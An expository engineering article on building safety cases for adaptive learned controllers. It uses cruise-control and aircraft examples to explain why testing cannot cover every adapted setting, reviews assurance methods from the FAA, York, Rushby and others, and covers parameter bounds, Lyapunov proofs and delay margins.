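# Safety cases for learned controllers whose adaptation cannot be enumerated in advance

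## Learned controllers that adapt, and why testing cannot cover them

A learned controller is a control system whose control law, the rule that turns measurements into commands, comes wholly or partly from machine learning. Some learned controllers are fixed after training, while others keep changing as they run an aircraft, an engine or an insulin pump, which engineers call online adaptation. An adapting controller can correct for unforeseen damage or wear, but it can also arrive at untested internal settings, which makes it hard to show in advance that it is safe.

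### Basic control terms

In a car's cruise control, the car is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. The controller compares the measured speed with the speed the driver has set and moves the throttle to reduce the difference, called the error. Each correction affects the next measurement, which makes the system a feedback loop. The gain, K, is how strongly the controller reacts to the error. With K = 5, an error of 1 km/h moves the throttle by 5 percentage points.

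How well a gain works depends on the car. Let b be the speed in km/h that the car picks up in one second from one extra percentage point of throttle. Ignoring drag, delay and the limits of the throttle, an error e turns into this a second later:

e(next) = (1 − bK) · e

The error dies away if bK is between 0 and 2, and control engineers then call the loop stable. If b is 0.1, a gain of 5 halves the error every second. A gain of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so a car that is 2 km/h too slow is soon 3 km/h too fast, then 4.5 km/h too slow. If the car then tows a heavy trailer and b drops to 0.04, the gain of 25 that was dangerous before becomes the best setting, because it removes the whole error in one second. The gain of 5 now removes only a fifth of the error in that time.

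Designers never know b exactly. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides by Rushby from the research institute SRI International, lists how a real aeroplane differs from the model used to design its controller: actuator performance, rivets, dents, paint, dirt and weight distribution. A controller that keeps working despite such differences is called robust.

### Fixed, scheduled and adapting controllers

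A car maker worried about trailers could train a neural network (a web of weighted sums with adjustable weights) on recordings of good driving, then freeze the weights before sale. The frozen network would be unusual software, but it would not change in use. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an aircraft fuel gauge built this way. Its developers trained a network to turn sensor signals into a fuel level, fixed the weights, and showed mathematically that the output stayed well behaved between the test points. After that, the gauge raised much the same concerns as a conventional one.

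The maker could instead fit a sensor to the trailer socket and store two gains, 10 without a trailer and 25 with one. A table like this, fixed before operation, is called a gain schedule. Jacklin (2008) points out in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that a scheduled controller is non-adaptive at any one flight condition, so engineers can simulate and fly each entry at the condition it was made for.

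The remaining option is to have the controller estimate b. After each correction, it estimates b by dividing the change in speed by the change in throttle, then sets K to 1/b. A rule like this, which turns measurements into parameter changes, is called an adaptation law. With the trailer attached, 10 points of throttle add 0.4 km/h, so the estimate is 0.04 and the gain becomes 25. When the driver unhitches the trailer, the gain is still 25, so the correction for the next 2 km/h error overshoots by 3 km/h. The controller then re-estimates b and lowers the gain to 10.

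A hill does more harm. Without the trailer, 10 percentage points of throttle should add 1 km/h, but a slope of about 2.5 per cent takes away 0.9 km/h in the same second. The controller therefore estimates that each point of throttle adds only 0.01 km/h, and it sets the gain to 100. At the next error of 2 km/h, it commands 200 percentage points of throttle, which means full throttle. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that real systems can also adapt to noise instead of the plant's true behaviour. Rushby worries that the controller and the adaptation mechanism, which now share one task, may interfere with each other.

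Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish adaptive controllers, which use real-time feedback on their own performance to refine their parameters, from scheduled ones, which only look up values set by earlier analysis. By that definition, the trailer-socket table is not adaptive, even though its gain changes on the road.

In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (University of York, 2007), Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues reach the same verdict on a controller that responds to air pressure, because engineers can say before operation what it will do. But they doubt that a hard boundary exists, and instead define adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could mislead. Their example is the program that runs a neural network. It is deterministic, and a developer could build it to the strictest software standard, but checking only that program would not show what the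 learned rules make the aircraft do.

The FAA study's test is easier to apply because it requires only a block diagram. The York definition is broader and also covers a frozen network if nobody has examined what the network learned.

York distinguishes off-line adaptation, which ends during development, from on-line adaptation, which continues in operation. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) uses "learned AI" and "learning AI" instead, because "online" might suggest an Internet connection. A controller with no link to the outside world can still adapt online. Online adaptation also doesn't have to be continuous, since some systems update their parameters only periodically or only when a fault triggers the change.

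### Why anyone wants adaptation

The usual reason for making a controller adaptive is damage. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft that loses part of a wing and needs a controller matched to how it now flies. Jacklin argues that a gain schedule cannot supply one because the possible degrees of damage and control-surface failure are infinite. Wear also changes how a system behaves, but more slowly. Controllers may also need to adapt to individuals, since a unit of insulin lowers one person's glucose much more than another's, and a single patient's response shifts with exercise and illness. Designers of fixed controllers handle this variation conservatively, which reduces performance. Fixed controllers can also add certification work. Rushby notes that an aircraft may need as many as 30 gain schedules, each of which has to be certified.

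An adaptive controller should be judged against a sufficiently robust fixed controller, which is a strong alternative. In the car, a single gain of 14 cuts the error by at least 56 per cent every second, with or without the trailer, and needs no sensor or learning. Jacklin reports that good practice is to use a non-adaptive design wherever one performs acceptably. Wilkinson and colleagues add that an adaptive controller can be less robust than a fixed one if it takes a long time to refine its parameters.

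A fixed gain can handle only limited variation in the plant. If b could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, the best fixed gain is about 18, and in the worst case 82 per cent of the error remains after one second. If damage reverses the response, so that a command to speed up slows the vehicle down, no fixed gain works both before and after the damage. Adaptation is therefore most useful where the plant can change drastically, which for an aircraft mostly means through damage.

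Damage is also the hardest case to assure. Any assurance has to assume something about the damage, such as whether a surface came off cleanly or is flapping, and Rushby thinks it almost impossible to state a useful assumption. He is not persuaded by the accidents that advocates of adaptive control cite, such as the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, and would rather improve the aeroplane. He finds adaptation more attractive for modest jobs like improving trim and reducing the number of gain schedules, with a conventional controller as a safeguard.

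### Safety cases and functional safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the fixed cruise control, the claim might be that this car model, towing up to two tonnes, always returns to its set speed. The argument is that the loop is stable whenever bK stays between 0 and 2. The evidence would include measurements of b, track tests, and checks that the software applies the intended gain. The case covers only the stated use, so fitting a stronger engine, which raises b, would invalidate it until someone measured b again.

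Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It includes a valve that shuts off a furnace's gas when the flame goes out, but not a wall around the furnace, which protects people without having to operate. Under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, engineers identify a hazard, define a safety function to deal with it, and assign that function one of four safety integrity levels according to how dependable it must be. A learned controller may carry out the safety function itself, or it may be the source of the hazard, as when the cruise control commands full throttle on a hill and a separate cut-out on the brake pedal has to stop it.

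Wilkinson and colleagues write that safety assurance normally assumes engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Machine learning makes that assumption harder to meet even without adaptation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of aviation regulators in September that the behaviour of machine-learning systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements. With online adaptation, that behaviour also changes after approval.

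### The enumeration problem

Wilkinson and colleagues identify two obstacles to testing. One is that adapted parameters are generally real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Nobody can show by test or review that the system meets its requirements at all of them.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so testing could cover every value of a single parameter. A cruise-control gain stored as a 32-bit floating-point number can take about 19 million values between 5 and 25. A rig running a million tests a second would try them all in about 20 seconds.

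Exhaustive testing becomes impractical when a controller has many parameters. A controller with 20 parameters, each tried at only 10 levels, has 10^20 combinations to test. At a million tests a second, that would take 10^14 seconds, or about 3 million years. Doubling the number of levels multiplies the number of tests by 2^20, roughly a million, and raises the time to about 3 trillion years. Even then, the tests would cover only the chosen values. To establish how the controller behaves between them, engineers need the kind of mathematical bound that the fuel gauge's developers worked out.

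This count also ignores how the controller reached each setting, which affects how the car behaves. The car overshot after the trailer came off, for example, because the gain was still the one it had reached while towing. If every parameter can go up one level, go down one level or stay put at each update, there are about 3.5 billion possible moves per update and some 10^95 possible sequences of moves over ten updates.

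Ordinary software, including the software that aircraft fly on every day, also has far too many possible inputs to test them all, but testers can reason from the cases they tried to the cases they didn't. They sort inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program treats alike, so that one test can stand for many. They also measure how much of the code their tests have exercised. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted counterparts of both methods for the settings a controller can learn, and reported in 2016 that none were known.

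The other obstacle is that the tester may not know what result to expect. For an error of 2 km/h, the right output from the fixed cruise control, which has a gain of 5, is 10 points of throttle. The adapting one might output 20 points or 50 for the same error, depending on where the car has been and what it was pulling. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the exact state "has evolved through learning, is unobservable, and, therefore, unknown."

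In a laboratory, an engineer can record every parameter and calculate what the output should be, so "unobservable" seems too strong. But a match between the calculation and the output shows only that the software follows its adaptation law, not that 50 points of throttle is a safe command. York made the same complaint about the neural-network program.

Approving each new setting as it arises is also impractical, because a controller that updates 50 times a second goes through 180,000 versions in an hour. The FAA accepts in its roadmap that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, and concludes that assurance must address the learning itself. In 2024 it still classed such systems as a research topic. In Europe, the draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, but this does not necessarily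 mean that it covers learning in service.

The car is a small example of what addressing the learning itself could involve. Suppose engineers have established that b always lies between 0.04 and 0.1, and they restrict the adapted gain to values between 5 and 19. Then bK always lies between 0.2 and 1.9, and the error shrinks by at least a tenth every second. This holds for every gain in the range, in whatever order the controller reaches them, so nobody has to test 19 million values. But most real plants have several interacting quantities instead of one speed error, and such a plant can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the settings keep changing.

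## How the safety argument is structured

### A claim about every setting

A case for the fixed cruise control can rest on tests of the one gain it uses. A case for the adapting version has to cover gains that nobody has tried, so its top claim takes a different form:

For every θ in Θ, under assumptions A1 to An, the hazard does not occur.

Here θ (theta) stands for the adapted parameters and Θ (capital theta) for the declared range of values they may take. In the car, θ is the gain K, Θ is the range from 5 to 19, and assumption A1 is that b lies between 0.04 and 0.1.

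The hazard needs a number too. Suppose the maker decides that the car must never stray more than 9 km/h from its set speed. Assumption A2 is that slopes and wind never add or take away more than 0.9 km/h in one second, which is roughly the effect of a 2.5 per cent hill. With d for that disturbance, the error a second later is:

e(next) = (1 − bK) · e + d

With the gain in that range, the first term is at most 0.9 times the old error. An error of 9 km/h can therefore become at most 0.9 × 9 + 0.9 = 9 km/h. A car that starts within the limit stays within it, whichever gains in the range the controller uses. The hill that earlier pushed the gain to 100 now pushes it only to 19. The controller's estimate of b is still badly wrong, but the claim does not depend on that estimate.

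In a plant with several interacting quantities, the claim has to cover every sequence of settings θ that the adaptation law can produce, not only each fixed setting.

The top claim for the car needs five others to support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An error of up to 9 km/h is harmless | A hazard analysis covering following distances, bends and drivers' reactions |
| The gain never leaves the range 5 to 19 | Review and tests of the limiting code, including start-up and memory faults |
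| Within that range, the error never exceeds 9 km/h | The calculation above, checked independently |
| A1 and A2 hold on the road | Measurements of b in empty, loaded and towing cars, and data on slopes and wind |
| The real car follows the equation | Track tests of predicted against measured speed, and timing tests of the software |

The argument still relies on testing, but mostly to support the assumptions and the model rather than to sample the controller's behaviour. It establishes the top claim only if all five supporting claims hold.

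### York's choices for an adaptive aircraft

Alexander and colleagues sketch the upper levels of such an argument for unmanned aircraft. They divide an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe regions. They assume that conventional control laws can already deliver normal flight, so adaptation is mainly useful for enlarging the abnormal-but-safe region and shrinking the unsafe one, for example after wing damage.

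The developer then has to choose how to argue that the risk is acceptable. One option is to claim that the adaptive aircraft is at least as safe as a conventional one. It must behave the same wherever the conventional aircraft is safe, which York explains as close enough to make no material difference to safe flight. It must also stay safe in some situations where the conventional aircraft would not, and the part that deals with damage must not add risk while the aircraft is undamaged.

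The other option is to argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a standard test in British safety law. The developer has to show that adaptation brings a safety benefit, that no other technique could bring it, that the cost of reducing the risk further would exceed the benefit, and that the remaining risk is tolerable.

The adapting cruise control would fail on either argument. Under the same assumptions, a fixed gain of 14 leaves at most 44 per cent of the error after each second, which keeps the car within about 1.6 km/h (0.9 / 0.56) of its set speed. The adapting controller is guaranteed only to stay within 9 km/h. It may do better on most days, but the evidence doesn't support a tighter bound in the safety case.

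York also offers two ways to validate the controller. The first is back-to-back comparison, in which engineers give the adaptive and conventional controllers the same situations and check that they respond alike. This works well until the conventional controller can no longer cope, which is where adaptation is supposed to help. Beyond that point, York relies on simulating hypothetical damage and asks NASA, the report's intended reader, for guidance on how to define and validate the hypotheses. The second is to validate the adaptive controller on its own, by showing that the aircraft handles acceptably in every region.

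Safe bounds can be built into the adaptive controller, or a separate monitor can impose them by changing the controller's commands. York warns against limiting each actuator separately, because a damaged aircraft may need the unusual actuator movements that such limits forbid. It prefers limits on the motion of the whole aircraft. A monitor that enforces these limits needs the authority to overrule the controller, which makes the monitor harder to certify. If certifying it proves too difficult, York suggests building the bounds into the controller. Either way, the safety claim has to exclude some damage, since no controller can save an aircraft that is too badly damaged.

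The last choice is whether to switch from a conventional controller to an adaptive one after damage, or to use a single adaptive controller throughout the flight. Switching requires the system to detect the damage. Sensors generally cannot do this directly, so the system has to infer from the aircraft's motion that the aircraft has left the region of normal control, quickly enough to prevent a crash and accurately enough to avoid false alarms. A single adaptive controller needs no such detection, but the safety case must then show that it is adequate everywhere, including in the ordinary flight that a conventional controller could already handle.

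These choices depend on one another. The easiest case to defend probably combines a conventional controller for normal flight, back-to-back comparison and a detected switch, because most of the evidence is then conventional. However, that case relies heavily on the switch. For an adaptive controller that flies all the time, built-in bounds and validation in its own right fit better, and that argument is the closest to the claim about every θ in Θ.

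Engineers normally derive a safety-case pattern, a reusable piece of argument, from cases that have already succeeded. No safety cases for adaptive flight control existed, so the York team worked from first principles and thought it "highly improbable" that every pattern would last. A catalogue by Alexander, Kelly and McDermid, *Safety Case Patterns*, followed in 2008. Experience was still limited when the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, published the third version of its assurance objectives for autonomous systems and judged them unproven in practice.

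### Writing parts of the case as theorems

York left its arguments in ordinary language, where a missing assumption is easy to overlook. Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), proposes writing parts of the case as theorems:

A1, …, An, S ⊢ C

The safety argument is a theorem stating that the claim C follows logically from the design S and the assumptions A1 to An. A proof tool will not accept the theorem until the list of assumptions is complete, and some tools also produce a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the claim fails.

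The cruise-control claim has this form, but it is missing an assumption. The calculation left out the fact that the throttle cannot open beyond 100 per cent. A car might need 85 per cent throttle to pull its trailer on a level road. On the hill, the remaining 15 points add 0.6 km/h each second while the slope takes away 0.9. The car therefore loses 0.3 km/h every second and is more than 9 km/h too slow within half a minute, whatever the gain. The missing assumption, A3, is that at least 22.5 points of throttle remain in each direction, since 22.5 × 0.04 = 0.9. The maker must justify A3 as well, perhaps by limiting the weight of the trailer.

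Rushby's example is a self-checking pair, based loosely on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. Two computers calculate the same commands from the same sensor data, and a checker raises a fault flag if their outputs differ. The claim is that, unless the flag is raised, the output is what a fault-free computer would produce.

Rushby described the pair in an abstract model and had a tool search it for counterexamples. The tool first found that both computers could fail at once and produce the same wrong output. He excluded that case with an assumption and added the component that distributes sensor data to the two computers. The tool then found that this component could send them different data while their outputs still agreed, and that it could send both of them the same wrong data. The pair turned out to need three assumptions:

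1. If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
2. If the computers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
3. If the computers receive the same input, that input is correct.

The tool proved the claim with all three assumptions and found a counterexample when any one was removed. Each assumption also creates a task for the engineers, who have to look for causes that could make both computers fail alike, have the checker compare inputs as well as outputs, and study how the distribution of sensor data can go wrong. Rushby notes that people often assume this distribution is a simple task with simple faults, so an informal argument could easily have skipped it.

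The tool found those problems only after Rushby added the distributor to the model. It could not have detected that the two computers shared a power supply, for instance, because the model contained no power supplies. The proof also compares the pair with an ideal controller but does not establish whether the ideal controller is safe.

The argument has another gap for adaptive controllers because Rushby, to keep the example short, assumed that each output depends only on the latest sensor data. An adaptive controller's output also depends on what it has learned, so one brief difference in sensor data could leave two healthy computers with different parameters. Their outputs might then keep differing, and the checker would report a fault although neither computer had failed. Rushby planned to examine an explicitly adaptive system in later work. He also suggested using the assumptions in the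 case to derive monitors that determine when an aircraft should switch to adaptive control.

### Methods for systems that change

Another way to cover settings that nobody has listed is to argue about a single step of adaptation. *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* (Hauge and Stølen, 2011) takes this approach in SACS, a pattern language for safe adaptive control software. SACS links patterns for requirements, designs and safety cases. A safety-case pattern has to state the objective of adapting, the condition that holds before a step, how the step preserves safety, the condition that holds afterwards, and how much the system may vary as a result.

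The safety argument uses mathematical induction. If the system starts safe and every step keeps a safe system safe, it stays safe however many steps it takes. In the car, the condition before and after each step would be that the gain lies between 5 and 19 and the error is at most 9 km/h. The calculation above shows that one step preserves it.

One SACS design, Trusted Backup, runs an adaptive and a conventional controller in parallel, with a monitor and a switch that determine which one has control. Hauge and Stølen point out that a developer who adds adaptation only to improve performance cannot argue that it improves safety, and must instead show that the risk is acceptable or that the adaptation is suitably constrained. By the time of *SaCS* (Hauge, 2014), the name stood for Safe Control Systems and the method had grown into a general library. Hauge tried it on early designs for a nuclear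 plant's control system and a railway interlocking.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their template for change has three main claims: the changes the stakeholders agreed on are adequate, engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and the organisation has the means to manage further change. The evidence includes impact assessments, regression tests and a signed-off update of the safety case.

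That suits a new software release, which somebody has time to approve, but not a controller that updates itself 50 times a second. Adelard addresses this problem in a single row of its table of possible objections, which covers changes too frequent for the framework to capture. It suggests monitoring performance continually and identifying acceptable regions of change for parameters. The second suggestion amounts to declaring Θ, but the template gives no method for choosing the region or showing that it is safe.

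*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its pattern for continuously evolving systems compares each new version with the previous one, using dated evidence traceable to earlier versions. An adaptive controller could fit this pattern if a version were defined as the adaptation law together with Θ, so that only a change to either created a new version.

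AMLAS-RL, the most detailed recent method for reinforcement learning, builds the safety argument in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*). Engineers can return to an earlier stage when a later one fails, but no stage covers a controller that keeps learning after deployment. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) had outlined an argument that included safe reconfiguration and continuous monitoring. Imrie and colleagues describe that argument as high-level theory.

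The method's own example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and keep collisions to 10 per cent. It reached the goal in 60.2 per cent of the developers' 1,000 trials. A separate verification team then started it close to an obstacle in 250 trials. The success rate fell to 57.6 per cent and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed and its developers had to return to an earlier stage of the method. With so few trials, the drop in the success rate could be due to chance. The original pass could be too, since 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of 58 per cent.

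Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) deal with change during operation more directly in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. They attach runtime conditions to individual claims, so that a violated condition reopens the claim that relied on it. So far they have built only the part of their framework that works before deployment.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes safety proofs that leave the limits of an uncertain model as symbols, which the controller fills in and tightens as it learns. In the car, such a proof could allow any gain between 0.1 and 1.9 divided by b, for whatever range of b is currently known. If the controller established that b was between 0.04 and 0.05, it could raise its gain to 38 without a new proof. But if the trailer came off and b jumped to 0.1, the same gain would multiply the error by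 −2.8 every second. The proof's value therefore depends on the method for updating the limits, and the paper calls sound and efficient updating a great challenge.

### Can a convincing argument hide a flaw?

Critics object that a long safety argument can look sound and still be wrong. Rushby considers this objection reasonable, and in his slides *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* he reports that John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws in several example cases. The best-known failure is the case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts.

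The safety researcher Nancy Leveson sees confirmation bias as a problem in safety cases, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Even small flaws in a safety argument can matter. The AMLAS-RL vehicle is required to spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the reported evidence is an average of about 16 steps per mission, which is compatible with many missions far above 20. Formal notation does not prevent such mistakes. The formulas for the same vehicle swap the codes for arrival and collision, so the first one, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results suggest that the team checked the property it had intended, but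 a reader could easily miss both mistakes.

One reply to the concern about confirmation bias is that other ways of approving systems may be no better. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the bias would not equally affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard the bias as a credible problem, but they reject objections that rest on false premises, such as that developers always write the case at the end. They add that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth the cost. The reply is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with a checklist, but it gives no reason to trust a particular case.

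A more practical response is to have people look for flaws in the argument. Adelard's templates record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or believe its opposite, and keep them visible until someone answers them. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest trying to refute the claim with a counter-case. For the delivery vehicle, recording a defeater such as "the average may hide long stays" would have exposed the weak evidence.

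Quantifying confidence in the argument looks less promising. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report, found little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Newer work has the same weakness. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) update confidence during operation and demonstrate the method on a simulated driving function that detects construction cones. The demonstration shows how the confidence value changes, but not whether it is trustworthy.

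Rushby's theorems answer part of the objection, because a tool can check every step from the assumptions to the claim. People still have to judge whether the assumptions are true. The maker of the cruise control might never have measured a car with a more powerful engine, for which b is 0.12. In that car, a gain of 19 would make the error grow by 28 per cent every second. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only cars with b up to 0.1.

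## Limits on the parameters the controller may reach

The cruise-control argument works because the error shrinks at every gain between 5 and 19. To use the same argument elsewhere, engineers have to choose the set Θ, ensure that the parameters cannot leave it, and prove a property that holds on every path through it. Alexander and colleagues found this approach attractive for adaptive systems because the safety argument then depends mainly on the bounds instead of on what the controller has learned.

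### One check for every adaptation history

Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, such as an aircraft's pitch rate, and let x' be the rate at which x changes. The plant is

x' = ax + u

where u is the command and a describes what the plant does without control. If a is −1, a deviation dies away by itself. If a is 2, it grows more than sevenfold every second. The engineers know only that a lies between −1 and 2. The controller applies u = −kx and may adapt the gain k anywhere between 3 and 8.

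To prove stability, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that keeps decreasing. Here V = x²/2 is enough. Its rate of change is

V' = x · x' = (a − k)x²

The factor a − k is largest when a = 2 and k = 3, where it equals −1. V' therefore never exceeds −x², and every deviation shrinks by at least 63 per cent each second.

This calculation does not depend on how the gain k reached its present value or how it will change. V would still fall if k rose slowly, followed a faulty estimate, or jumped between 3 and 8 a thousand times a second. A single check at the worst corner of the rectangle of possible values of a and k therefore covers every adaptation history.

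### Keeping the parameters inside

The simplest way to enforce the range is with a range limiter, which replaces any gain below 3 with 3 and any gain above 8 with 8 after each update. Wilkinson and colleagues list real-time limiters on the learned parameters and the controller's inputs among the techniques for keeping an adaptive flight controller stable in operation.

Projection does the same job more gradually. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, set out the rule in full. The designer picks a smooth, bowl-shaped function f of the parameters. Θ is the region where f is at most 1, and an inner set is the region where f is at most 0. If y is the rate of change that the adaptation law asks for, the parameters actually change at the rate

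θ' = y − f(θ) · (∇f ∇fᵀ / ‖∇f‖²) y, if f(θ) > 0 and yᵀ∇f > 0

θ' = y, otherwise

The gradient ∇f points straight out of the set. In the inner set, the rule changes nothing. In the border strip around it, the rule removes a growing share of any outward movement, from none at the inner edge to all at the outer edge, where the parameters can only move along that edge or back inward. Lavretsky and colleagues prove that parameters that start in Θ never leave it, for any y.

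A common version of the rule for a single parameter gives limits that are symmetric about zero, such as −8 to 8. *Model Reference Adaptive Control Allocation for Constrained Systems* (2019) uses separate lower and upper limits for each parameter, which a range such as 3 to 8 requires. With a border strip 0.5 wide at each end, a suitable function is

f(k) = (k − 3.5)(k − 7.5) / 2.25

At k = 7.8, f is 0.57, so the rule lets through 43 per cent of any upward change and all of any downward change.

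This proof assumes that the parameters change continuously, but a digital controller changes them in steps. If k is 7.9 and the adaptation law computes a step of 1, the rule reduces the step to 0.22 and k becomes 8.12, which is outside the range. The software therefore also needs a simple limiter after the projection. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend modelling a digital controller in discrete time, which would expose this kind of gap.

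Projection also preserves the usual proofs that adaptation works, provided the ideal parameter value θ* lies in the inner set. Those proofs add the distance between θ and θ* to the Lyapunov function, and under this condition projection cannot increase that function. If the ideal gain is 9 and k has reached 8, however, projection stops k from moving closer to 9. The gain stays in its range, but the proof that adaptation reduces the error no longer applies.

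Limits also make adaptive controllers more tolerant of things the designers left out. According to *Classical d-Step-Ahead Adaptive Control Revisited* (2019), classical designs typically handle noise, changing plants and unmodelled dynamics poorly, but adding projection, which keeps the parameter estimates within set limits, typically keeps the state bounded under bounded noise and gives some tolerance of plant changes and unmodelled dynamics.

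### Plants with several interacting quantities

When a plant has several interacting quantities, x becomes a list of numbers, and the plant and controller together follow x' = A(θ)x, where A(θ) is a matrix that depends on the adapted parameters. Checking each fixed setting is then no longer enough. Take a mass on a lightly damped spring whose stiffness k the controller adapts between 1 and 4:

x'' + 0.1x' + kx = 0

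At any fixed stiffness k, the swinging dies away. But if k is 1 whenever the mass moves away from the centre and 4 whenever it moves back, the mass passes the centre 78 per cent faster each time than the time before.

To rule out such sequences, engineers look for a common Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, that decreases at every setting. They need one positive definite matrix P, which makes V positive everywhere except at zero, such that

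P A(θ) + A(θ)ᵀ P ≺ 0 for every θ in Θ

The symbol ≺ 0 means the matrix on the left is negative definite, so V falls wherever x is not zero. Since P does not depend on θ, V does not jump when the parameters do, and so it falls along every path through Θ.

The condition still covers infinitely many settings, but checking the corners of Θ is sometimes enough. *A Common Lyapunov Matrix Approach to the Exponential Stability* (Li, Zhu and Nagahara, 2026) requires Θ to be a polytope, meaning a flat-sided set with finitely many corners, and A to be affine in θ, meaning that each entry is a constant plus fixed multiples of the parameters. Every setting is then a weighted average of the corners, and the matrix in the condition is the same weighted average of its values at the corners. A weighted average of negative definite matrices is negative definite, so the condition holds throughout Θ if it holds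 at every corner.

The spring becomes provably safe if its damping rises from 0.1 to 2. With v for the velocity, take V = 4.5x² + 2xv + v². At the two corners,

V' = −2x² + 3xv − 2v² for k = 1

V' = −8x² − 3xv − 2v² for k = 4

Both are negative unless the mass is at rest at the centre, because the magnitude of 3xv never exceeds 1.5x² + 1.5v². These two checks therefore cover every stiffness from 1 to 4, however the stiffness changes within that range.

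Checking only the corners of the parameter range can miss instability when the controller depends nonlinearly on a parameter. Suppose the controller in the first example adapted a parameter θ between −1 and 1 and set its gain to k = 1 + 4θ². Both corners give a gain of 5, which is stable even when a = 2. But θ = 0 gives a gain of 1, and the deviation grows. The designer could avoid this by treating k as the parameter.

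A failed search for P doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because a system with changing parameters can be stable even when no quadratic function certifies it (*Polynomial Lyapunov Functions and Invariant Sets from a New Hierarchy*, 2024). *An Optimization Approach to Verifying and Synthesizing K-Cooperative Systems* (2019) gives a spring-damper example in which the quadratic search fails, and instead builds a Lyapunov function with flat-sided level sets.

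The search also covers instantaneous jumps that a real controller might never make. In *On computational issues for stability analysis of LPV systems*, Mozelli and Adriano (2018) ran it on 600 randomly generated chains of masses, springs and dampers, in which up to three springs could vary. It failed for 12 chains, including 6 of the 50 in the largest group. When they assumed a limit on how fast the springs could change and let V vary with the parameters, they could certify all 600. For the largest group, this raised the average computing time from half a second to 106 seconds, although a simplified version took 6 seconds. An adaptive controller can enforce such a rate limit in software as easily as it enforces a range.

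The number of corners doubles with each parameter. The 20-parameter controller from the enumeration problem has about a million corners, far fewer than its 10^20 combinations but still enough to make the calculation large. In the NASA slides *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) advises designers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible. Li and colleagues add that the usual solvers give only numerical certificates. An assessor can check the solver's P at each corner with exact arithmetic, and so does not need to trust the solver.

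### A delay the model left out

The first example assumed that commands take effect at once. If sensors, computing and actuators together delay them by τ seconds, the plant and controller follow

x'(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

At the edge of stability, the deviation oscillates without growing or shrinking. Substituting an oscillation of frequency ω (in radians per second) gives k cos ωτ = a and k sin ωτ = ω, and therefore

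τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

For a = 2 and k = 8, the critical delay is 1.318 / 7.746, or about 0.17 seconds. If the real delay is 0.2 seconds, gains above about 6.6 make the oscillation grow. The original proof covers gains from 3 to 8, including the unstable ones between 6.6 and 8, because it is correct only for a plant without delay.

The delay also makes the highest gain the most dangerous, rather than the lowest, while a gain of 3 tolerates a delay of about 0.38 seconds. A team that had concentrated its tests on the low end of the range would have run too few tests at the most dangerous gains.

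These figures hold only for fixed gains. To allow for a changing gain, engineers can bound how much x could change during the delay. In the worst case, this gives the condition 10τ < 1/3, so the proof covers every variation of k between 3 and 8 only for delays below about 0.033 seconds. Between 0.033 and 0.17 seconds, every fixed gain is stable, but this proof does not establish whether a changing gain is.

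*Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible* (Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues, 2017) proves that an adaptive controller with projection stays bounded for delays up to 4.78 milliseconds. In the paper's simulations, the controller failed only when the delay exceeded 245 milliseconds, about 50 times the proven limit. Nguyen complains that some Lyapunov-based predictions are too conservative to be practical, and this gap illustrates the problem. If the actuator had a 20-millisecond delay, the theorem would not apply, and the safety case would have to rely on simulation and tests, which cannot cover every path.

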